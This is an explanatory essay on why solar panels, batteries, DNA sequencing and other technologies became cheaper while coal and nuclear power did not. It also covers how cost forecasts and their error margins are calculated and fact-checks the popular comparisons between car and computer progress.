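A typical solar panel factory made about 17,000 modules a year in 1980, 81,000 in 2001 and 3.35 million in 2012. The researchers assumed that the costs of labour, electricity and equipment per module fall by about 17% each time a factory doubles in size. On that assumption, the growth from 2001 to 2012 alone cut these costs by 63%.

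Kavlak and colleagues also grouped the causes by type of work. They attribute 59% of the fall from 1980 to 2012 to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning by doing, which they define as small improvements from repeated, routine production. Under the same grouping, the share from research and development went from 61% before 2001 to 43% afterwards, while the share from economies of scale rose from 19% to 47%.

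Solar modules fit the unit-size explanation, but these figures suggest that practice on the production line, by this definition, mattered little. Small units helped more by letting companies build huge factories and run cheap experiments, which count as research in the study. The model of design complexity also fits in one respect, because many different improvements contributed similar amounts, which may be why costs fell so steadily. But the parts were not independent. Larger wafers, for example, could increase the share of defective products.

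The share of the fall attributed to each cause depends heavily on the cost formula. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet covered almost the same years as the first column and attributed 46% of the fall to larger factories, compared with 8% here. Nemet assumed that all costs, including materials, fall as a factory grows, and he left materials other than silicon out of his list of causes. Both studies found that higher efficiency mattered a great deal, so that finding is more secure than the share for factory size.

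Some of the progress came from the chip industry. Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers mostly used silicon wafers that chipmakers had rejected, and they borrowed methods for growing crystals and slicing wafers. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry caused at most 23% of the fall in panel costs. In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019), the solar engineer Martin Green argues more broadly that their method misses chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. Calculating how much money thinner wafers saved cannot show whether anyone would have made them if a few careers had gone differently.

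### Batteries and DNA sequencing

Lithium-ion batteries also come in small, factory-made units, and their price fell by about 97% in the three decades after they went on sale in 1991. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applies the same method to one standard size of cylindrical cell and estimates that its cost fell from about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour between the late 1990s and the early 2010s.

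The largest cause, at 38%, was fitting more charge into the same cell. Its capacity rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours, so the cost of the metal can per unit of charge would have fallen by 45% even if the can had not become cheaper. The same applied to other costs that did not depend on the charge stored, such as factory labour. Cheaper materials for the cathode (the positive electrode) contributed 18%. Costs other than materials contributed 14%, though the researchers' estimates range from 1% to 26%.

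Research and development caused about 54% of the fall in cost, economies of scale nearly 30% and learning by doing 2%. Chemistry and materials science alone account for about half of the fall. For instance, manufacturers replaced some of the cobalt in the battery cathode with cheaper metals. Such work is hard to describe as a random search among existing parts, because chemists had to discover which combinations of materials would work.

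Data for the late 1990s are scarce, and most are from close to 2000. The study also stops in 2015, so it cannot explain later price falls. Factories grew rapidly, as they did in solar manufacturing, and scale may have become more important since then.

The trend in DNA sequencing costs changed much more abruptly. Until the mid-2000s, laboratories mostly used machines that separated DNA fragments in thin tubes, typically 96 at a time. In 2005, companies began selling massively parallel machines that attached hundreds of thousands of fragments to a surface, and later models attached many millions. A camera recorded a chemical reaction on all of them at once, which spread the cost of the chemicals, the camera and the operator's time over far more fragments.

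The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from roughly $100 million in 2001 to under $10 million in late 2007, when the large centres were about to switch to new machines. By late 2011 it was under $10,000. Refining the old method produced most of the roughly thirteenfold fall before the switch. The switch then cut the cost nearly a thousandfold in less time.

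Both general explanations help explain the change in DNA sequencing costs. Each fragment needed only a tiny spot on a surface, and engineers could add more spots without redesigning the chemistry for each one. But the design-complexity model assumes that the links between parts stay the same, so it cannot predict when someone will invent a new design. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a change in design complexity should change the slope of the cost curve. A forecast made from sequencing costs in 2006 would therefore have missed the later break in the trend.

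### Coal and the price of fuel

Sunlight is free, but a coal-fired power station has to keep buying fuel. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, traced the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. They divided it into three parts:

cost per kilowatt-hour = fuel + operation and maintenance + construction

fuel = delivered price of coal / (energy in the coal × efficiency)

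Efficiency here is the share of the coal's energy that leaves the plant as electricity. It rose from less than 3% in the earliest plants to about 33% by 1960, which cut the coal needed per kilowatt-hour by more than 90%. The American average then stayed at 32% to 34% for half a century. The steam cycles of current plants have a theoretical limit of around 46%, and losses in boilers, turbines and generators reduce that by about 30%. Even if engineers removed all these losses, a plant would need only 28% less coal.

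Average efficiency kept rising in Europe and Japan, so physics does not fully explain the plateau. Hotter steam at higher pressure needs more expensive materials, and American companies apparently found that the fuel savings were not worth the extra construction cost.

The coal study also suggests that coal prices have no long-term trend because coal is a traded commodity. If everyone expected the price to fall next year, buyers would wait and sellers would try to sell sooner, so the price would fall now instead. Better mining can still make coal cheaper, but higher wages or poorer seams can cancel the gain.

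Electricity from a power station that burns fuel can't cost less than the fuel. Suppose that fuel stays at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, while everything else starts at 3 cents and gets 5% cheaper every year. The total falls from 5 cents to about 3.1 cents over the first 20 years, or 2.4% a year. Over the next 30 years it falls by only about 1% a year, to 2.2 cents, even though the non-fuel costs are still falling by 5% a year.

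The construction cost of power stations per kilowatt fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls caused at least part of the increase. Buyers got the same amount of electricity at a higher cost, but people living downwind got cleaner air, which cost per kilowatt does not measure.

Solar modules and batteries have a weaker version of the same problem, because raw materials make up a larger share of their cost as manufacturing gets cheaper. Materials other than silicon rose from 32% of a module's cost in 1980 to 51% in 2012, and cathode materials rose from 29% to 34% of a battery cell's cost. But manufacturers can use less of a material or replace it, as battery makers did with cobalt, whereas a coal plant can't replace coal.

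### Why nuclear plants became more expensive

Fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power, so the cost depends mostly on construction. American reactors begun in the 1970s cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those begun in the late 1960s. In France, where one state-owned utility built dozens of similar reactors, costs rose less steeply. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) says that nuclear costs have risen worldwide, but points to South Korea as evidence that a country can learn to build reactors more cheaply.

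Both general explanations could account for slow improvement in reactors. Reactors are among the largest units in the energy industry, builders assemble much of each one on site, and a change to one safety system can affect many others. But neither explanation accounts for rising costs. In the design-complexity model, engineers reject every change that raises the total cost, so the cost can never rise, and something outside the model must have caused the increase.

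In the United States, new safety rules often forced builders to change nuclear plants already under construction. Utilities also ordered many different designs, so a lesson from one plant did not always apply to the next. Delays increased interest costs. If a company borrows at 7% and spends the money evenly, interest adds about 19% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 43% if it takes ten. Some of the extra spending made reactors safer, but cost per kilowatt does not measure that benefit or the reduction in air pollution from coal plants.

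Differences between countries are the best evidence that large size alone does not make costs rise. South Korea's reactors were as large as many in the United States and France, but its costs did not rise. South Korea built a few standard designs repeatedly, with much the same companies, which probably helped. But France also standardised its reactors and its costs still rose, so standardisation is not enough. With so few countries to compare, it is hard to separate the effects of regulation, wages, management and design.

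*Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that early cost estimates for large industrial and nuclear projects predict the final cost poorly, and that average overruns grow as design and construction proceed. A cost curve that uses final costs for old plants and budgets for new ones can therefore show an improvement that never happens.

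### Electrolysers

Many energy projects, such as electrolyser plants, combine factory-made units with work on site. An electrolyser plant uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Atouife and Jenkins divide its cost into three parts: the stack (where the water splits), the supporting equipment (such as compressors and tanks), and the design, permits and construction. The stack comes from a factory, but the other two parts make up most of the cost.

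Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of 20% for electrolyser stacks and 10% for the rest of the plant. They base these rates on experience with similar technologies because electrolysers are too new for reliable measurements. Suppose a plant costs $2,000 per kilowatt, of which the stack is $600. The first doubling of production cuts the total cost by 13%. After ten doublings, the stack's share of the cost has fallen from 30% to 12%, and the next doubling cuts the total by only 11%. The learning rate for the whole plant moves towards that of its slowest-improving component, much as a bottleneck slows improvement in the design-complexity model.

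The result also depends on which stacks count towards experience. The two main kinds are alkaline stacks, which use relatively cheap materials such as nickel, and proton exchange membrane (PEM) stacks, which need platinum and iridium. The world has about 24 gigawatts of electrolysers, almost all alkaline, with only about 1 gigawatt of PEM. At a learning rate of 20%, halving the cost of a stack takes about three doublings. If PEM makers learn only from PEM, they can halve the cost with about 9 gigawatts of PEM stacks and $3 billion of sales. If both kinds share one learning curve, it takes about $60 billion of sales, because each doubling starts from a much larger total.

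Neither assumption is clearly right, because the two kinds of stack differ in materials and manufacturing, but some knowledge of one probably applies to the other. The twentyfold difference comes from deciding what to count as one technology, before measuring how fast it improves.

A cheaper stack can be shipped anywhere, but a crew's experience installing stacks in China does not make construction cheaper in Texas. Atouife and Jenkins calculate that the cost of supporting equipment and construction in the United States in 2030 would differ by about $215 per kilowatt depending on whether the learning comes only from American projects or from projects worldwide. Solar power offers some evidence that experience with site work lowers costs locally. Companies trade modules around the world, yet the other costs of rooftop installation remain much higher in the United States than in Germany or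 Australia.

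## Forecasting how far a curve will run

Forecasters usually predict the cost of a technology by extending its past trend. Estimating how wrong the forecast might be is harder, but they can do it by hindcasting, which means hiding the later part of a record, forecasting it from the earlier part and measuring the error.

### Six formulas tested on the past

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas from earlier research on their 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data up to a certain year, compared its forecasts with the later costs, and repeated this for other years.

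| Formula | Cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best, by a small margin |
| Wright, one year late | cumulative production a year earlier | close to Wright |
| Moore | time | slightly worse than Wright over long horizons |
| Goddard | production in that year | worse over short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | yearly and cumulative production | worse over long horizons |
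| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | fitted the past well but forecast badly |

The researchers dropped Nordhaus's formula from the final comparison. The other five performed similarly, and errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The test also favored Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, because it used actual production levels that a real forecaster would not know in advance.

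Nordhaus's formula failed because of overfitting. It matched accidents in the past data as well as the trend. Adding information can make forecasts worse in this way. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested yearly predictions from 2005 to 2023 of whether the best performance in various product capabilities would advance. In most years, a model using four facts about past advances was more accurate than one that also used twenty facts about the products on sale. When the larger model gave advances a high probability, they also happened less often than it predicted.

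Nagy and colleagues found that the errors in their hindcasts grew steadily with the horizon, the number of years between a forecast and its target. They measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and actual costs. The square root of that error grew by about 0.025 with each additional year of horizon.

Their forecast for electricity from home solar panels used data up to 2009. The central estimate for 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the expected error gave a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, the estimate was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grew from a factor of two after 11 years to more than five after 21. These ranges show typical errors, so many outcomes should fall outside them.

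### A formula for the margin of error

Farmer and Lafond calculated the margin of error from a model known as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, and it is negative for an improving technology. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. In this random walk model, a shock has a lasting effect. If a shortage raises the price by 10%, later changes start from the higher price. A forecast from a line fitted through the whole record returns to the old trend at once, as if the shortage's effect were temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially over short horizons.

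To forecast τ years ahead, add τ times the drift to the latest log cost. With a drift estimated from m yearly changes,

variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year adds a variance of σ², so τ years add τσ². The second term comes from uncertainty about the drift. The drift is estimated by averaging m yearly changes, so the estimate has a variance of σ²/m. Forecasting τ years ahead multiplies any error in the drift by τ and the variance by τ², which gives τ²σ²/m. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data.

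Short records therefore make long forecasts very uncertain. The error in a 20-year forecast has a standard deviation of 10σ when the forecast is based on five yearly changes, and 5.7σ when it is based on 33. The estimated drift is the difference between the last and first log costs divided by the number of yearly changes, so an unusual price in either the first or last year also distorts the forecast.

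Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on six years of costs. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice what it predicts. The likely reason is autocorrelation. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. If θ measures this link between successive shocks, the variance increases by a factor of roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). A θ of 0.63 best matched the errors, and it nearly doubles the variance.

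Forecasts also improved as the researchers used more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest span they could test widely. This suggests that improvement rates don't often change permanently, because if they did, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

Two facts suggest a little extra caution. Progress tended to be slower than forecast beyond about 11 years, although few records are long enough to show this. The test also covered only the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over their whole record, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones those would be.

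### Solar modules in 2030

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The record gave 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead, so the calculation is:

1. The log cost changes by 17 × −0.10 = −1.7.
2. The central forecast is 0.82 × exp(−1.7), or about 15 cents per watt.
3. Without autocorrelation, the variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58, so the standard deviation is 0.76.
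4. The 95% range is 1.96 standard deviations either side, a factor of exp(1.96 × 0.76), or about 4.4 each way.

The table also accounts for autocorrelation, using Farmer and Lafond's full formula. The value of 0.25 is an average of the estimates for individual technologies, weighted by number of forecasts.

| θ | 95% range for 2030, cents per watt | Chance that modules cost at least as much as in 2013 |
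|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 67 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 to 90 | 3% |
| 0.63 | 2 to 113 | 5% |

The central forecast is 15 cents by 2030 in every row, but the chance of no progress at all varies fivefold, so quoting only the central forecast leaves out most of the method's results.

The same calculation gives a central forecast of 30 cents for 2023, which can now be checked. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the cost of a module that year at about 26 cents in 2020 dollars, or slightly less in 2013 dollars. The forecast was close, but one success is weak evidence that a range this wide is right.

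The margin of error can be enormous for a fast-improving technology. DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83 over 12 yearly changes. A ten-year forecast from these figures has sequencing becoming about 4,400 times cheaper, with a 95% range of roughly a thousandfold each way, even assuming no autocorrelation. Further progress is therefore very likely, but the price in ten years is highly uncertain.

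The same method can estimate when one technology will undercut another. Suppose a rival to solar modules cost a third as much in 2013 and its price has no trend. With a drift of −0.10, solar's cost takes 11 years to fall to a third of its 2013 level, so solar has an even chance of being cheaper by then. By 2030 the chance is about 72% if the rival's price stays fixed, and 66% if it is as volatile as solar's.

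### Forecasting from production

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the method to Wright's law. They assume that the yearly change in log cost is proportional to the yearly growth in log cumulative production, plus a shock. Without autocorrelation, this gives

variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + F²/P)

where F is the total growth in log cumulative production over the forecast period, and P is the sum of the squares of its past yearly growth. If cumulative production always grows at the same rate r, then F = rτ and P = r²m. The second term becomes τ²/m, as before. If future growth is only half as fast as past growth, that term falls to a quarter, because the forecast extends the curve over half as many doublings.

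The researchers compared the two laws on 51 products, again using actual production. Wright's law did only slightly better. For solar modules, they measured a learning rate of 23% while cumulative production grew 37% a year. If that growth continues, both laws predict that the cost will fall by 11.4% a year, with almost the same margin of error.

Moore's law is simpler to use while production grows steadily. Wright's law is more useful when the growth rate changes, but only if production causes costs to fall.

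### Does production make costs fall?

Lower costs also raise production, because cheaper products attract more buyers. Nordhaus built a model to show how much this can mislead. If cost falls 5% a year regardless of production, demand grows 10% a year for other reasons, and each 1% fall in price adds 1% to sales, then production grows by about 15% a year. Fitting Wright's law gives w = 5/15, a learning rate of 21%. That is close to the rate for early aircraft, even though production has no effect on cost in this example.

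A second problem is that costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, such as better materials from another industry. Adding time to the formula can't separate these causes from the effect of production when cost and output both change steadily, because the data fit equally well whether the fall is attributed entirely to time, entirely to production, or half to each.

Cumulative production adds up many years of output, which smooths away sudden changes. If production grows 10% a year and that growth typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points. Separating the two effects therefore requires a period when production rose and fell sharply for reasons unrelated to cost.

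### American factories in the Second World War

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American production in the Second World War, when military needs largely determined how much factories made. In 1940 price was one of twelve official criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 only three criteria remained, and price was not among them.

Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. Monthly output dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to the peak, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. The total number of cars made so far therefore explains the fall in labour better than monthly output does.

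The researchers used three datasets to estimate the effects of cumulative production and time together. The table converts their coefficients to learning rates. "Time" includes every improvement that did not depend on how many units factories had made.

| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to production experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% |
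| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 46% |

Experience and time thus contributed roughly equally. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Costs therefore do fall faster when production grows faster, but an ordinary learning curve can exaggerate the effect. If half of the measured effect for solar modules came from time, doubling cumulative production would by itself cut their cost by 12%, not 23%.

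The estimate of one half is an average over very different products, some of which became much cheaper with experience and others hardly at all. The result for contract prices is also fragile, because the effect of experience disappears when each branch is given its own time trend. Nobody knows exactly how much factories had made before the war, so the researchers had to estimate it. Other plausible estimates of this prewar output raise the share due to time, but not above about 70%.

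In this study, "experience" also includes anything else that tends to grow with production, such as product research or investment in new machines. Mishina, however, rejected cumulative production as the cause of productivity growth at Boeing's B-17 plant, because productivity stopped growing when output fell. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs in large numbers. Modern programmes to make a technology cheaper usually support several generations of design, so the wartime shares may not apply to them.

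### Estimating a ceiling

A forecaster who expects a limit can fit an S-curve and estimate its ceiling. On a logistic curve,

ceiling = current level / fraction by which growth has slowed

Suppose a measure follows a logistic curve, first grew at 30% a year and now stands at 100. If it now grows at 28.5%, growth has slowed by a twentieth, which implies a ceiling of 2,000. An error of 1.5 percentage points is small for real data, but the true rate could then be as low as 27%, which implies a ceiling of 1,000, or as high as 30%, which gives no sign of a ceiling. If growth had instead halved to 15% by the time the measure reached 100, the estimated ceiling would be 200, and the same error would only move it to between 182 and 222.

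*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses 120 mature technologies to estimate how uncertain S-curve forecasts should be. Its S-curves describe how widely people use a technology, which usually has a ceiling, rather than its cost or performance. It gives a 90% probability that solar power will supply between 18 million and 290 million gigawatt-hours in 2050. Even with a method designed for such forecasts, the top of the range is 16 times the bottom. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) argues that S-curves describe regularities in past data and do not cause anything, so a good fit does not guarantee that a technology will follow the rest of the curve.

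A known physical limit is better evidence of a ceiling than a fitted curve is, but it applies only to a particular measure. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) lists the clock speed, power use and single-task performance of processors as measures that have levelled off or slowed sharply. Under Dennard scaling, each shrink raised clock speed by 40%. Extending that trend from the mid-2000s over ten more shrinks would have produced a forecast of a 29-fold rise, which did not happen. Yet transistors per chip and calculation per dollar kept rising.

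A solar panel can't convert more than 100% of the sunlight that reaches it, so a panel with an efficiency of 13%, as in 2012, could become at most 7.7 times as efficient. We can't infer much about cost per watt from this limit, because that cost has fallen mostly for other reasons. A physical limit restricts cost only where producers can't work around it, as with the fuel in a coal-fired power station.

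### Forecasts that were too hopeful or too cautious

Farmer and Lafond report that experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They point out that experts can have a stake in the result or copy one another. Extrapolating from past data also has a weakness, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past, so they recommend using both methods.

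Official energy forecasts have made the opposite mistake with solar power. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) writes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions. Baumgärtner and Farmer looked at about 570 cost projections for solar and wind power from 13 economic models, taken from the database behind the IPCC's sixth assessment report. In several scenarios, the world has less solar capacity in 2040 than it already has.

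About 85% of the scenarios' solar cost projections for 2040 were higher than Baumgärtner and Farmer's central forecast. Much of the gap arises because many scenarios overstate the current cost of solar power. Once this is corrected, most of them agree well with the central forecast. The scenarios' wind projections agreed with the central forecast for wind without correction. For both technologies, however, the scenarios cover a narrower range of costs than the past record justifies.

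A temporary pause can also look like the end of a trend. Solar costs rose for some years before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive. Nagy and colleagues nevertheless projected that the long-term decline would continue, and it did. Under the random-walk model, a few bad years are normal for a technology with costs as volatile as solar power's.

### Solar and wind power, country by country

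In November 2026 Baumgärtner and Farmer applied these methods to the cost of solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind power in 68. They began by dividing the cost into parts:

cost per kilowatt-hour = (investment × yearly repayment rate + yearly upkeep) / yearly output

Here investment, upkeep and output are measured per kilowatt of capacity. The repayment rate depends mostly on interest rates, and output depends mostly on sun or wind. Investment includes the main equipment (solar modules or a wind turbine) and everything else, such as installation, wiring and permits.

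Since 1990, solar panels and the other upfront costs of solar power have each become about 12% cheaper a year. Wind turbines have become 4% cheaper a year, but the other upfront costs of a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines produce cheaper power but are harder to install, which cancels out the savings from builders' experience.

If these trends continue, the unchanging costs will keep wind power above about $35 per megawatt-hour. The central forecast for 2050 is $43 for wind and $8 for solar, excluding the cost of storing electricity for nights and calm days. A single curve fitted to the total cost of wind power would miss this floor. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis without the latest years, and the results agreed with what happened. The floor depends on installation costs staying flat, so a cheaper way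 to put up large turbines would lower it.

They also tested whether they could forecast how far each country's costs differ from the world average. They used five years of data at a time to estimate how quickly these differences shrink, then compared the forecasts with data from later years. For solar installation and other non-module costs, about 85% of a country's difference (in logarithms) remains from one year to the next. A country that is 50% more expensive than average should therefore be about 20% more expensive after five years. Two-year forecasts had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual differences for solar and 0.63 for wind.

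This supports the method for national differences, but it is not a new test of the worldwide trends. Baumgärtner and Farmer did not hindcast those because two short series would be too few for a meaningful result. They rely instead on earlier tests with dozens of technologies.

The forecast for 2050 also depends on which law holds. At current growth rates, solar and wind power would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. The slowdown doesn't affect cost under Moore's law, which puts solar power at $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, but under Wright's law solar power would cost $12 to $15. This difference is small compared with the margin of error of either forecast, and solar power ends up much cheaper than wind under both laws.

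## Checking comparisons between cars and chips

Since at least 1978, people have explained progress in computing by imagining a car that improved as fast. The Week's *The Great Shrink* (2017) describes cars as the standard analogy for how much computers have improved. Most versions apply the factor by which computers improved to a car's price, speed or fuel economy, so they are easy to check: the ratio between the imaginary car and a real one should match the recorded improvement in computers.

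### From a $2.50 Rolls-Royce to a $25 car

The historian James Cortada found the earliest known version of the comparison in *Fortune* of 5 June 1978. An article on business computing quoted an unnamed IT executive, who said that if car makers had matched the computer industry's progress over the previous 30 years, they could offer a Rolls-Royce for $2.50 with an official rating of 2 million miles per gallon. The comparison may be older than the article, and Cortada asked other historians for earlier examples.

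The $2.50 price did not exaggerate computing's progress. If a Rolls-Royce cost $50,000 in 1978, $2.50 is 20,000 times lower, which takes an improvement of 39% a year for 30 years. In Nordhaus's series, computing per dollar improved by about 57% a year between 1945 and 2006. Thirty years at that rate would be an improvement of about 750,000 times, which would lower the car's price to 7 cents.

*Computerworld*, a trade newspaper, soon put the line in an advertisement for itself. Jack Rochester, a senior editor there at the time, sent a copy to the web page *If cars were like computers* and dated it to about 1980 or 1981. The advertisement kept the executive's figures. Later versions changed them:

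| Version | Price of the car | Miles per gallon | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed executive, *Fortune*, 1978 | $2.50 | 2 million | |
| *Computerworld* advertisement, about 1980–81 | $2.50 | 2 million | |
| A British version | £2 | 3 million | 45,000 horsepower; six fit on a full stop |
| Robert X. Cringely, *InfoWorld*, 1989 | $100 | 1 million | explodes once a year, killing everyone inside |
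| Credited to the computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum | $10 | 1 billion | a 200-page manual for opening the door |
| Credited to Gordon Moore | less than the cost of parking it | 500,000 | |
| Bill Gates, November 1997 | $27 | | cereal for one cent |
| Credited to Gates from about 1998 | $25 | 1,000 | |

If people had recalculated the joke as computers improved, the car would have become cheaper. With 57% improvement a year, the $2.50 Rolls-Royce of 1978 would have cost less than 2 cents by 1989, but Cringely's cost $100. Most of these numbers were probably chosen for effect.

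Some of the attributions are also doubtful. Cringely's is fairly secure, since Hoizey (2004), in *If the automobile had followed the same development as the computer…*, and the quotation site WIST (2004) both trace it to *InfoWorld* of 6 March 1989, with slightly different wording. (Several writers used the pen name Cringely.) The evidence for Moore is much weaker and comes from *Moore's Law*, a discussion on a forum for Prius owners, where flynz4 copied the quotation from a Portland newspaper that gave no occasion and no date beyond "years ago".

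According to the transcript in Snopes' *car balk*, Gates did compare cars with computers at the COMDEX trade show in November 1997, but without the references to General Motors and fuel economy that people usually quote. He said that a mid-sized car and a box of cereal had each roughly doubled in price, and that if they had followed the PC industry, the car would cost about $27 and the cereal about one cent.

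The $27 price is plausible. If the car cost $10,000 before its price doubled, a drop to $27 is a 370-fold fall. Counting from the launch of the IBM PC in 1981, that is an improvement of about 45% a year.

The figure of 1,000 miles per gallon came from a joke that was circulating by early 1997, in which the computer industry boasts to "Detroit" and Detroit asks who would want a car that crashes twice a day. Within about a year, people were telling it about Gates and General Motors. Someone then added a list of other faults, and later versions presented the list as a press release from Jack Welch, whom they called the head of General Motors. Snopes points out that Welch ran General Electric and that the press release was invented.

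### The $500 airliner

People usually trace the aircraft version to the *Scientific American* article *Personal computers* (Toong and Gupta, 1982). In its familiar form, the comparison is that if aircraft had developed like computers over the previous 25 years, a Boeing 767 would cost $500 and circle the globe in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel.

Each of the three figures implies a different factor. The table uses rough values for the price of a real 767, $50 million, and its fuel use, three gallons per mile. The plane's average speed, 462 miles per hour, comes from Gordon.

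| Measure | Imaginary 767 | Implied factor | Improvement rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $500 | 100,000 | 58% |
| Fuel economy | 5,000 miles per gallon | 15,000 | 47% |
| Speed | 75,000 miles per hour | 160 | 23% |

The price matches the record for computing almost exactly, but the speed does not follow from that record. An aircraft 100,000 times as fast as a 767 would circle the globe in about two seconds, though 20 minutes is perhaps easier to picture. Even a 20-minute flight would require three times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

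Real airliners improved far more slowly. The National Academies' *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century* (1992) reports that fuel burned per seat in long-range cruise fell by more than 64% over 30 years for aircraft with ranges under 4,000 miles, and by more than 55% for those with longer ranges. Fuel efficiency therefore improved by about 3.5% and 2.7% a year. Even these slower gains saved a great deal of money. US airlines spent nearly $11.5 billion on fuel in 1990, and without a 55% saving they would have spent about $14 billion more on fuel for the same flights.

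### Intel's Beetle

In May 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, opened a celebration of the 50th anniversary of Moore's law by comparing chips with a 1971 Volkswagen Beetle. Lashinsky (2015), in *Intel celebrates Moore’s Law… with Gordon Moore*, reports the factors he used. The Daily Astorian's *Moore’s law turns 50* (2015) adds that the factors came from comparing Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, with a fifth-generation Core i5, and that Intel's engineers had calculated them only roughly. The fourth column below gives figures for the real car, calculated backwards from the comparison.

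| Improvement in chips | Factor | Imaginary Beetle | Implied 1971 Beetle | Improvement rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3,500 | 300,000 miles per hour | 86 miles per hour | 20% |
| Energy efficiency | 90,000 | 2 million miles per gallon | 22 miles per gallon | 30% |
| Cost | 60,000 | 4 cents | $2,400 | 28% |

The multiplication is about right. A real 1971 Beetle had a top speed of a little over 80 miles per hour, got somewhat more than 22 miles per gallon and cost just under $2,000. At that price, the imaginary car would cost 3 cents instead of 4, a small difference for a rough calculation.

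But none of the three factors matches Moore's law. Doubling every two years for 44 years multiplies a quantity by 4.2 million, and a Beetle that much faster would travel at more than half the speed of light.

The choice of 3,500 for performance also needs explaining. The 4004 ran at 740 kilohertz, and 3,500 times that is 2.6 gigahertz, a normal clock speed for a Core i5. Krzanich's "performance" was therefore probably clock speed, which leaves out everything else that made processors faster. (A report of the same talk, CIO's *Gordon Moore is still amazed at how Moore's Law shaped the tech*, gives 60,000 as the increase in clock speed. That must be a mistake, since it would mean a 44-gigahertz processor.) Other measures of the same progress give very different cars:

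| Measure of progress in chips since 1971 | Factor | Top speed of the imaginary Beetle |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, Krzanich in 2015 | 3,500 | 300,000 miles per hour |
| Computing power, *The Economist* in 2016 | 400,000 | 34 million miles per hour |
| Transistors per chip, to 2015 | 760,000 | 65 million miles per hour |
| Instructions per second, Intel in 2011 | 1 million | 86 million miles per hour |

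Krzanich's four-cent price has a different problem, which is that he was almost certainly using "cost" to mean the cost of one transistor. Going by an earlier Intel promotion, for the 4004's 40th anniversary in 2011, a dollar bought about 37 transistors in 1971 and close to 2 million in 2011. That is an increase of 54,000 times, close to Krzanich's 60,000.

The chip as a whole became more expensive. With 2,300 transistors at 37 to the dollar, the 4004 cost about $62. The 2011 processor had about 430,000 times as many, or roughly a billion. At 2 million to the dollar, it cost about $500, about eight times as much as the 4004.

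If a Beetle cost $2,000 in 1971, the accurate comparison would therefore be 430,000 Beetles for about $16,000, rather than one Beetle for four cents. Each car would still cost about four cents, but the offer is much less attractive because a driver can use only one car at a time, while a computer can use a billion transistors at once.

The $62 is close to the 4004's original price, which suggests that Intel did not adjust it for inflation. American consumer prices rose nearly sixfold between 1971 and 2015. If Krzanich's factor of 60,000 also ignores inflation, transistors per dollar improved by about 34% a year in real terms, not 28%.

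### *The Economist*'s Ferrari

In March 2016, *The Economist* used a faster car, the Ferrari Daytona, which it called the world's fastest in 1971. It said that if cars had improved at the same rate as chips, the fastest would now reach a tenth of the speed of light. Tech Design Forum's *Still using Moore’s Law to beat up on the automotive industry?* quotes this claim along with the growth in transistors per chip, from 2,300 to 1.75 billion.

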